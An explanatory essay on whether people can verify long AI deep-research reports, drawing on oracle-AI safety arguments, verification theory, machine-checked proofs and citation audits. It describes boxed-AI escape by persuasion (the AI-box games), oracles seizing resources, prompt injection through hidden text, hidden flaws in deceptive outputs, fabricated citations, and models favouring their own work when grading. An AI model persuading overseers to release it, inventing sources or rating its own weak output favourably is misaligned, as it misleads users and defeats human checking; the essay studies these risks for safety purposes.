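# Can People Check Long AI Research Reports? Checkability as a Safety Condition for Oracle AI

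## What oracles and deep-research reports are, and why checking was meant to keep people safe

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that affects the world only through the answers it gives to questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum that hosted much of the debate, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People who wrote about oracles mostly had in mind a system far more intelligent than any human, and wondered whether limiting it to answering questions would make it safer.

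The nearest thing to an oracle in everyday use is a deep-research agent, an AI system that searches many sources over many steps and writes a long cited report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes the company's version as drawing on hundreds of online sources to produce, in tens of minutes, a report at the level of a research analyst. If the report is wrong, most of the harm comes when somebody relies on it. Safety therefore depends heavily on checkability, which is how well a given person, with given time and tools, can tell whether an answer is right before acting on it. Checkability depends on the person as well as the answer, so an engineer with a free week may be able to check a report that a minister with a free evening cannot.

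### Why an AI that only answers looked safer

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with two other kinds of AI, genies and sovereigns. Katja Grace summarises the comparison in *Superintelligence 15*, written for a reading group on the book. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly to pursue long-range objectives. If people are prepared to confine a genie physically, it might be better to give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints instead of actions. A blueprint has no effect until someone builds from it, which gives that person a chance to inspect it first.

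In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a follow-up to his main paper on the subject, Stuart Armstrong gave more reasons to prefer oracles to autonomous AIs. A system that has no manipulators and communicates only through text cannot use a factory to escape. People would also agree more easily on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build their own values into an autonomous AI, but they would all describe a safe oracle as one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong used the length of the description as a rough measure of difficulty. By that measure, a safe oracle is many orders of magnitude easier than a safe autonomous AI, though he added that readers need not take the measure too literally. The description also leaves out some of the difficulty, because an oracle must judge what matters to the person asking when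 it chooses which true things to include in an answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that a system needs goals even to answer questions, because finding a good answer requires it to decide what to learn and how to think, and to pick one response from an enormous number of possible ones. The LessWrong entry gives an extreme example, in which an oracle with the goal of accuracy might convert everything outside its box into computing hardware.

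Armstrong worried most about persuasion. Yudkowsky had played a boxed AI in five games with volunteers who stood to gain ten dollars if they kept him in, and in three he persuaded them to let him out. Armstrong also feared technology with a flaw that nobody could detect. This danger doesn't depend on persuasion, because someone can ask for a design and be unable to see what is wrong with it.

### Which questions to put to an oracle

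Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, then colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the worry into practical advice in section 3.1 of *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They advised people to prefer questions whose solutions they can check independently, reverse and understand. They contrasted asking for a better bulldozer with asking for a new world economy.

The bulldozer is the better request because engineers can check the design without trusting the oracle. They can read the drawings, build one machine, test it against the old model in a quarry and scrap it if it performs poorly. There is no comparable way to test a new economy before adopting it. People would have moved their savings and changed their jobs to suit the new system by the time a fault showed, and nobody understands even the present economy well enough to judge a replacement from its design alone.

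Understanding and independent checking can prevent mistakes before anyone acts, while reversal helps only afterwards, when a check has missed something. When a decision can't be undone, safety therefore depends entirely on the check. Research reports vary a lot in this respect. A comparison of three laptops is close to the bulldozer, while a report on how a country should reform its pensions is much closer to the economy, however many links it contains.

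Armstrong's follow-up paper also proposes a way to test an oracle by sampling. People would ask only questions that they could solve themselves, given enough time. After the oracle had answered, they would pick perhaps a thousand answers at random and test those exhaustively. They would wait until then to choose because an oracle that could work out which questions people meant to test might answer those differently. The test would give a good estimate of how far to trust the oracle, but only on questions whose answers people can check. How many questions that includes depends partly on whether judging an answer is easier than finding one, which is disputed.

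### The safety argument

Put as premises, the case for relying on human checks runs as follows.

1. The system affects the world only through people who act on its answers.
2. People examine an answer before they act on it.
3. When an answer is bad, the people who examine it recognise that it is bad.
4. People who recognise a bad answer decline to act on it.

If all four hold, bad answers do no harm, whether they are lies or honest mistakes. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on the system's motives, so people would not need to trust the system. For the same reason, honesty alone cannot repair the argument when nobody can check the answers.

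Human checking can be a weak safeguard even when each step usually works, because the success rates multiply. To take invented figures, suppose the system does act only through people, and they examine 80% of its bad answers, recognise 70% of the ones they examine, and decline to act on 90% of the ones they recognise. They then stop about half of the bad answers (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.5).

Product documentation provides evidence on the premise that a system acts only through people, because that depends on how its makers built it and what its users connect it to. Testing the premise that people examine its answers requires observing readers and reviewing recorded cases in which nobody checked.

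Most of the research concerns premise 3, that people recognise a bad answer. It includes theory about checking and finding, audits of citations, experiments in which experts look for errors, and estimates of how many hours a full check takes. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that a reader who follows a citation will almost always reach a working page on the right topic, but the page often does not support the claim.

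Grace raised a more general difficulty, about a genie that describes its plan before carrying it out. A short conversation must leave out nearly everything about the future the plan would bring. People will notice a subtle but disastrous detail only if the system points it out, and it cannot do that if it has not identified its own error. The reader of a report that condenses hundreds of web pages is in much the same position.

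Yudkowsky's games are a small piece of evidence that people sometimes act on what they know to be bad. His volunteers knew what they were supposed to refuse, and some gave in anyway. But five games with people already familiar with the idea show little about ordinary readers. Histories of real failures are more useful because they can distinguish readers who never checked from those who checked and went ahead anyway.

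### How a deep-research agent turns a question into a report

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for science, finds that these agents increasingly share one design: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesise. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, give a formal version with only three tools: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. Starting from a question *q*, the agent searches and fetches until it has a pool of documents *D*. A language model *f* with parameters *θ* then writes the report *r*:

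*r = f<sub>θ</sub>(q, D)*

Commercial systems add to this. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user describes the outcome they want and ChatGPT proposes a research plan, which the user can edit before the work begins. In the system described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent draws up the plan and gives parts of it to subagents, sometimes more than ten for a complex question.

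The agent then sends a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets. The agent chooses which pages to open and uses what it finds to write its next query. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that the agent can also write and run code to analyse data. Google's product documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, estimates that a typical task takes about 80 searches and costs one to three dollars. A larger version may run up to 160 searches. Most tasks finish within 20 minutes, and the limit is an hour.

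Deep-research systems have to condense what they read before they can write a report from it. Anthropic's subagents condense what they find and pass it to the lead agent. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe a similar chain in leading open-source systems. A "searcher" compresses pages into summaries and snippets, a "researcher" turns those into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. The paper compares the process to a game of telephone. A fact may change or lose its citation at each handover.

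The component that writes the report may therefore be working from notes about summaries of pages. Yu and colleagues describe how, when the outline includes a section that the notes have no evidence for, the model can fill the gap with what it learned in training. The resulting paragraph may read just like the ones around it.

Systems add citations at different stages. The open-source systems keep them with the notes. In Anthropic's 2025 design, a separate citation agent receives the finished report and the documents, and looks for the places where citations belong. A link added this way points to a document that the software matched to the sentence after it was written, which may not be where the sentence came from.

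### Where the agent fits the oracle picture

The user still gets a document, and much of the oracle picture carries over. OpenAI states that deep research uses only "read" actions in the apps a user has connected, never "write" actions that would change something there. Both companies also count on the reader to check the report. OpenAI says it provides citations and source links so that users can verify the information, and Google recommends reviewing the citations as a precaution against malicious web pages.

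A deep-research agent is even less like an oracle while it is preparing its report. Armstrong considered limiting an oracle to three replies, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", to slow any attempt at manipulation. A deep-research agent exchanges messages with the outside world for many minutes before its user sees a result. Google warns that hidden text in a file could manipulate the output. It also urges caution about letting the agent browse the web while it summarises sensitive internal data, because the data might leak, and reading the finished report carefully would not undo that.

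Some reports are also never read by a person before they are used. Haas and Tadepalli (2026) write in *Deep Research Max*, Google's announcement of its newer agents, that reports can serve as the first step in complex agentic pipelines, in which other AI agents continue the work. They also describe an agent that runs overnight and has reports ready for analysts in the morning, which at least lets the analysts read them before acting. If a pipeline passes a report straight to software that acts on it, premise 1 is false, however good human checkers are.

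### Four things a checker can test

Suppose a ferry company orders a report before repainting its fleet, and the report includes this sentence: "In a 2022 trial on six ferries, a silicone hull coating cut fuel use by 9%." The sentence links to the trial's published results. It makes a claim, meaning a statement that could be true or false, and a checker can ask four separate questions about that claim.

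The cited source may be fabricated, with no such results ever published. Checking whether it exists is usually the quickest test, but a dead link does not prove fabrication. Onweller and colleagues count a link as failed when the page has disappeared or is behind a paywall, and the page may be genuine in either case.

The checker also has to confirm that the source supports the claim. Suppose the results are real, but they give 9% for the two newest ferries and 4% for all six. The sentence then has an unsupported citation, which is a reference to a real source that does not contain what the report attributes to it. To catch the error, the checker has to open the document and find the right figure. Checking only that the page is about ferries and hull coatings would miss it.

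A claim can match the cited results and still be false. Perhaps the ferries sailed more slowly that year to save money, and the coating did nothing. To judge whether the claim is true, the checker needs to know how the trial worked and has to look beyond the cited page.

Research on these agents often uses one word for both truth and support from a source. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes factuality, which is whether a claim is true, from attribution, which is whether the cited evidence entails it. But Anthropic's grading rubric defines factual accuracy as whether claims match sources, and the "Fact Check" of Onweller and colleagues also compares a claim with the cited page. If its sources were wrong, a report could pass either test and still mislead the ferry company.

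A reader also has to check whether the report leaves out anything important. Suppose the coating did save 9%, but the report omits three other trials in which the saving vanished after the second winter. The sentence is true, but the company may still waste its money. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out this weakness soon after OpenAI launched its product. He wrote that a reader can catch most invented material by following the references, but cannot easily spot a crucial detail that the searches missed.

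Tests of single claims also miss omissions, because an omission leaves no sentence to test. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for deep-research agents, therefore scores coverage separately, using a rubric tied to a map of the subject that exists before the agent starts work. The ferry company has no such map to compare its report with.

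## When an answer is easier to check than to find

The ferry company could not have run the coating trial itself, but it can check the published results for the figure. Many answers are similarly slow to find but quick to confirm, and the case for letting people vet an AI's answers draws on that intuition. If this were true of every answer, users could catch an oracle's mistakes even if it were far more capable than they are.

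### Sudoku, factoring and the class NP

A person solving a hard Sudoku may try dozens of partial fillings and abandon them. A person who receives the completed grid only has to check that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are unchanged. Factoring works the same way. Someone who divides 8,051 by each prime number in turn will fail 22 times before reaching 83, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication.

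Computer scientists have a name, NP, for the class of problems with this feature. It contains yes-or-no questions, such as "can this grid be completed?", for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a checking program *V* and a polynomial *p* such that, for every input *x*,

*the answer to x is yes ⇔ there is a w, with |w| ≤ p(|x|), for which V(x, w) accepts*

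Here |*x*| is the length of the input, and the running time of *V* must also grow no faster than a polynomial in |*x*|. The evidence *w* is called the certificate. In Sudoku, *x* is the printed puzzle and *w* is the completed grid. The definition concerns puzzles of every size, not only the ordinary nine-by-nine puzzle, which a computer can solve in a moment.

The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker that can find the answer itself can ignore the certificate. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but most computer scientists believe they do. If they are right, some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

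The definition requires a certificate only when the answer is "yes". A completed grid shows that a puzzle has a solution, but not that the solution is the only one. For large puzzles, nobody knows of a short certificate of uniqueness, and the obvious method is to search through the possibilities. The difference between showing that something exists and ruling out anything else matters a great deal for research reports.

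### Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation

Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, extended the idea beyond computer science. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he claimed that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many domains, probably including research. His plan depended on this claim because AI systems would produce most AI safety research, while people would spend their time judging it and discard whatever they could not rigorously evaluate.

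Some of his examples come from ordinary life. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build one. He gives food supplements as an exception, because buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out what a pill contains. They can only take it and see how they feel, and the market is often full of poor products. Supplement buyers are as good at judging things as phone buyers, but normal use usually doesn't reveal a bad supplement's faults the way it reveals a bad phone's.

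Leike's evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that once had separate committees review the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. The committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, but they would have agreed on about 63% if each had accepted a quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's usual rate, at random. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, because two committees can miss the same error. Leike himself limited the conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

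He also named cases where the claim fails. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. A programmer who suspects code is malicious, and so cannot safely run it, may find it easier to write a new version than to find the hidden flaw.

Readers of a research report often have this last problem even when nobody means them harm, because they can't, for example, try out a pension reform and see what happens. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike asked whether anyone has a good system for working out which economic policies are good, and said he didn't know. The 2012 advice to ask checkable questions also used a question about economic policy as its example of what not to ask.

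In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Other answers take longer to check than to produce. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei adds that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Preparation can make checking faster, as when a teacher marks an exam with an answer key, but somebody has to write the key first.

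### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth thinks the familiar examples mislead because people take them from problems they already know how to check. NP is by definition a class of problems with easily checked solutions, so we can infer little about other problems from the fact that checking is easier than finding within NP.

His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and ends will do. But checking an answer is impossible in general, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

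One reply was that a checker doesn't have to judge every program. Suppose a supplier delivers a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and halts when it finds one. The customer can't tell whether it will ever halt, so they send it back and ask for a simpler one. The same commenter imagined ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile that arrives is 6.0000001 inches tall, the customer doesn't need a precise measuring instrument, because they can ask for more sand. Others added that a supplier could include a proof that the program halts, and that the customer could send back any proof that was too hard to follow.

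This reply works against the halting example. Turing's theorem is about a checker that must judge every input correctly, while people who vet an AI's answers can say "I can't tell" and lose only that answer. Wentworth's example shows that checking an answer isn't always easier than finding one, but it doesn't settle whether careful people can vet useful answers.

However, refusing any answer they cannot confirm protects people only if they know when they have failed to confirm one. If an answer has a hidden flaw, they may wrongly think they have confirmed it.

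Much of the debate was about how often that would happen. The commenter expected that if a program contained a trick, the checker would see it once somebody pointed it out. He cited a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had shown them where to look. Wentworth answered that people would not notice the tricks that nobody can point out, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence. The commenter proposed looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, in areas like software, where someone can settle an argument about a security hole by breaking in through it. Such a search is a better way to resolve the matter than intuition, and experiments on human checkers do something similar.

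Leike's proposal for supervising AI relies on the same effect. One model writes a large program, a second model points to possible bugs, and a person checks each one, which is much easier than finding it. But confirming that a bug is real doesn't show that no bugs remain. A commenter on Wentworth's halting example described the resulting loop, in which the AI reports a problem, people fix it, and the AI reports another, but they never learn that the program does exactly what they want.

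### Properties that people don't think to check

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, made a broader argument that doesn't depend on computability. He contrasted his views with those of Paul Christiano, a researcher who expects people to be able to delegate much AI safety work to AI. Wentworth predicted that if he researched his keyboard, chair or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find a fault that made his life worse and that he had never noticed. Buyers overlook such faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

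Commenters on the post objected that a chair is easy to check because you can sit on it. Wentworth replied that a person at a badly arranged desk unknowingly bends slightly to see the screen and gets a sore neck much later. The chair passes the obvious test but fails one that the buyer didn't think of. He argued that people can easily get someone else to make a thing with the properties they know how to check, but those properties rarely include everything they care about.

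He denied claiming that most important properties are hard to check. He said that if people's survival depends on a single property of an AI system that nobody can check, it is unsafe to leave the work to someone else, even if every other property has been checked.

Another commenter objected that Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is easy, when the disputed claim was only that checking is easier than finding. A refrigerator may have hidden faults, but most people would still do worse if they built their own. This argument is right as a defence of buying things or delegating work, but it supports relying on an oracle less well. If a question takes 1,000 hours to research and 100 hours to check, checking is ten times easier, but a minister with one free evening still can't do it. The premise that people recognise bad answers requires a check that fits the time and skill of whoever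 is going to act on the answer, however long the research took.

The two sides also assumed different standards for checking. Wentworth said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If the penalty for missing an error were death, he expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review. The other side replied that under such a rule nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That standard is enough for choosing a laptop, but it is a poor safeguard for an irreversible decision.

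### Checking a quotation and checking for omissions

When a report quotes a document and links to it, the quotation and link serve as a certificate. The reader opens the page, searches for the quoted words and reads the lines around them. That may take a minute, even if the agent opened a hundred pages to find the passage. Wei gives a similar example from BrowseComp, a test of web-browsing agents. Its questions often require searching hundreds of websites, but a person can usually check a proposed answer quickly against the conditions in the question.

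An omission has no certificate. Let *W* stand for everything published on a subject and *c* for a claim in the report. The reader may want to confirm two statements about *c*:

*Support: there is a document d in W that supports c.*

*No contrary evidence: for every document d in W, d does not contradict c.*

One document is enough to show that *c* has support. To show that no evidence contradicts *c*, the reader would have to go through all of *W*, much as a Sudoku player would have to rule out every other solution to show that theirs is the only one. The reader's task is harder because nobody has a complete list of what *W* contains.

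If a rival paint manufacturer sends the ferry company one of the longer trials that the ferry company's report left out, the company can confirm the omission in a few minutes. Without that help, it has to redo the search, and it should use different search terms because the original ones would probably lead to the same pages. If the new search finds nothing, the company has more reason to believe that the report left nothing out, but still no proof.

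A company that rejected every report it could not confirm was complete would lose the use of nearly all of them. It could instead accept the individual claims it had checked and treat the rest as leads. But it could not then accept the recommendation to repaint the fleet, because that depends on the balance of all the evidence.

The agent can make checking easier by providing a record of its searches and the pages it opened. A marine engineer might notice at once that the agent never searched for long-term results. Spotting a gap in a list of 80 searches is much easier than spotting one in everything published about hull coatings, but the checker still has to know what the list should contain.

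### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, people can sometimes confirm a claim about infinitely many cases by checking a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Nobody could establish that by trying numbers. In a machine-checked proof, every step is written so that a small trusted program can confirm it.

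Mathematicians often write such proofs in Lean, a programming language and tool for building proofs. The user defines the terms, states the theorem and supplies the proof. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, then checks that each step follows. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, notes that users can also export a proof and check it independently, so they don't have to rely on one copy of the software.

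This makes it safe to take proofs from an unreliable source. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense when it tries to prove that software is correct, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. Persuasive writing also has no effect on the kernel, so Armstrong's worry about persuasion doesn't apply to this narrow kind of answer.

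A small example from de Moura shows what is left for people to do. It defines a number *n* as odd if there is a whole number *k* with *n = 2k + 1*, and then proves that the square of an odd number is odd. The algebra is short:

*(2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1*

Now suppose someone types *2k + 2* in the definition by mistake. "Odd" then refers to the positive even numbers. Their squares are also even, so the theorem as written still has a valid proof, and the kernel will accept it. Only a person who reads the definition and knows what "odd" should mean will notice that the theorem is about the wrong numbers.

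Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but people have to confirm that this statement is the one they care about. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. Zvi Mowshowitz cautioned in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the proofs did not by themselves guarantee that each result was what its description claimed, though he thought it looked good so far.

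A statement usually takes far less work to read than its proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude, its AI model, produced the first complete machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read it. The statement of the theorem is one line long and relies on a few familiar definitions.

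A shorter proof is still worth having for other reasons. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to reduce the proof to 76,000 lines. The kernel could check either version, but the short one is much more useful to people who want to know why the hypothesis is true.

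### Mathematics and software in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that, according to these equations, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. A group of roughly 10,000 AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and writing it in Lean and verifying it took another 17. People could check the result even though it went beyond anything they had managed. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean verification gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct.

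The exact statement matters here as well. The official Navier–Stokes problem comes in four versions, labelled A to D. OpenAI's proof, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, establishes C and D. Someone told only that AI has solved Navier–Stokes might think the theorem covers a fluid with no force acting on it, which needs a separate proof. OpenAI drew the same distinction for the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Its agents had solved the version without a force, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved the version with one.

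People also checked an AI's ideas by reading them. In November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Running the algorithm on examples could not have replaced that work, because they claimed it was always correct and always fast, for networks of every size. Their case supports Leike's view that people can evaluate research they didn't produce, although they were specialists in a field with exact standards for what counts as a proof.

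Software proofs have limits that are easier to overlook. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found. One of the libraries is for RISC-V chips, a family of processors with an open design. Its proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

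That is a strong result, since ordinary testing could never cover every such input. It is also narrow, because it doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once, and it doesn't rule out wrong results. A customer who heard that the library was "proved secure" would probably assume the proof covered much more than it does.

Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof of correctness than handwritten code. How much such a proof helps depends largely on who writes down what "correct" means. Wentworth argues that expressing what he wants in a formal language would usually take at least as much work as writing the code, even when he understands what he wants well enough to try. He has the same doubt about a machine-checked proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him, because he could not tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about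 his values.

A report on pension reform has this problem throughout. A proof checker could confirm the arithmetic, and perhaps that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the country's workers or that the formal definition of a good pension system is correct.

### Open-ended work

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, described a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Wei offers an explanation, which he calls verifier's law. Developers train AI by having it attempt a task many times and rewarding the good attempts, so the easier it is to tell good attempts from bad, the easier it is to train the AI. Lean is nearly ideal for this because it can check huge numbers of attempts without human help, whereas no comparable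 tool can check whether a literature review chose the right studies.

If Wei is right, AI will tend to improve fastest on the tasks that people can check most easily. People who judged AI by its success at those tasks would then tend to overestimate its other work.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. They instead gave AI models tasks that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and they held the results to the standards they expect of people. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

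In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise a month later with six models, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are almost level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

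These tasks came from one organisation and were judged by its own standards, so the scores may not carry over to other workplaces. The test is also some evidence that open-ended work can be checked, because Epoch's graders could tell that the work fell short. They had a written list of requirements and coworkers who did the same jobs, which someone who orders a report on an unfamiliar subject usually lacks. Even with that help, Hong and colleagues say, the grading took more work than most benchmarks need.

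Having an AI model do the grading would be much cheaper, but Hong also found the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference could approve a weak report for the same reasons that led it to write one.

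## Citation audits: sources that do not exist

Software can check whether a research report's cited sources exist without judging the report's quality. A program requests each cited web address and checks whether a page comes back. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) ran this test on a large scale in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, then tried to repair the bad links.

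Many links fail because the page has disappeared, not because the model invented the address. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. A reader may still find a vanished page in an archive, which is impossible if the page never existed. Fresher search results would reduce dead links, while reducing invented addresses would take tighter control over what the model writes.

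### How the audit worked

The study used answers that ten systems had already written for DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Two of the systems were deep-research agents from Google and OpenAI, and the other eight were search-augmented models, which do a quick web search before answering. The study also collected 168,021 web addresses from three search-augmented models that answered experts' questions in 32 fields.

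A program requested every address. It counted a link as failed if the site returned an error, the connection broke or the request timed out. It did not count the "forbidden" error, which academic publishers often send to automated visitors. The program then looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A failed link counted as dead if the archive held a copy from any date, and as fabricated if it held none.

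The abstract gives 53,090 addresses for the ten systems, but the paper's counts for those systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the benchmark, 13 of which the paper excludes. The rates below come from the smaller set.

### Fabricated and dead links

Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed, and 3% to 13% showed no evidence of ever having existed. The table shows both deep-research agents and three of the search-augmented models.

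| System | Links per answer | Failed | Dead | Fabricated | Fabricated links per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research (Google) | 113.1 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% | 15.0 |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6.4 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o search preview | 3.9 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.3 |

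An average Google report contains about 21 links that fail, 15 of them fabricated, while an average OpenAI report contains about four, one or two of them fabricated.

The two deep-research agents together fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. The paper concludes that deep-research agents fabricate more, but only the results for Google's agent support that. Google's agent produced 73% of the two agents' links, so the combined rate mostly reflects its results. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the search-augmented average. Comparing two products built on Gemini 2.5 Pro is fairer. The rate was 4.8% with ordinary search and 13.3% with deep research, so something in the longer process probably increased fabrication.

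Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend pieces of several real web addresses into a plausible new one, and that OpenAI may restrict its agent to citing addresses the agent has visited. They could not inspect the internals of either product to check.

Four OpenAI search-augmented models together produced about 110 failed links, none of which were in the archive. Genuine search results include some pages that were archived before they disappeared, so this pattern suggests that the models wrote those addresses from memory.

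For the larger set of 168,021 addresses, the paper reports only failure rates: 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These addresses came from the search tools' records, not the finished answers, so a failure here may only mean that the search results were out of date. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

### Whether the true rates are higher or lower

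The authors call their fabrication rates conservative lower bounds, but the true rates could be lower because the method can count real pages as fabricated as well as miss fabrications. For example, if a small ferry operator posted its trial results in 2024 and took them down a year later, and the Wayback Machine never copied the page, the audit would class a link to it as fabricated. The authors acknowledge this kind of error in a footnote.

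One argument for the lower bound is that the audit never counted "forbidden" pages as failures, though some might be fabricated. But of 383 such pages opened in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites, so excluding them can have hidden very few fabrications. The audit also counted broken connections as failures, but in the same browser test, about half of 65 addresses with connection errors turned out to be live or merely blocked.

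A short calculation shows how much the gaps in the archive could matter. Let *d* be the share of links that the audit classed as dead, and let *a* be the fraction of vanished pages that the archive had copied. The share of links that are real but look fabricated is then

*d(1 − a) / a*

Nobody has measured *a* for these links. If it were 65%, the correction for OpenAI's agent would be 6.6 × 0.35 / 0.65, or about 3.6 percentage points, which is enough to explain its whole fabrication rate of 3.5%. The correction for Google's agent would be 2.8 points, which still leaves more than 10%. The archive would have to have missed about 72% of the vanished pages to account for Google's whole rate. So Google's agent very probably invented addresses in 2025, while OpenAI's may have invented hardly any.

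A separate audit by Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, found a similar pattern. They asked three systems from mid-2025 for references on eight research projects, then looked up each reference by its identifier, then its link, then its title. OpenAI's deep-research agent fabricated none of the 139 references they checked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter Google model with web search, fabricated 21 of 306.

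### Real papers with wrong details

Hell and colleagues found that only 3% of 641 references from the three systems were fabricated, but 64% described a real paper with at least one detail wrong. The first author was the detail most often wrong. OpenAI's agent again did best, with errors in 22% of its references.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, studied these errors more closely. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the full reference. They then compared nine fields, such as year, journal and page numbers, with publishers' records and other databases.

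The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. Most of the errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the fields and invented only 1.8%.

Accuracy also fell from 92.7% for famous papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, and accuracy on page numbers fell from 93% to 41%. The models searched for nearly all of the recent papers, so searching didn't make up for what they had not learned in training. Reports on the latest research will therefore have the least reliable references.

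A reader can ignore a wrong page number if the citation's link works, but a wrong DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper, may lead to a different paper or to none. Errors like these can also make a real source look invented.

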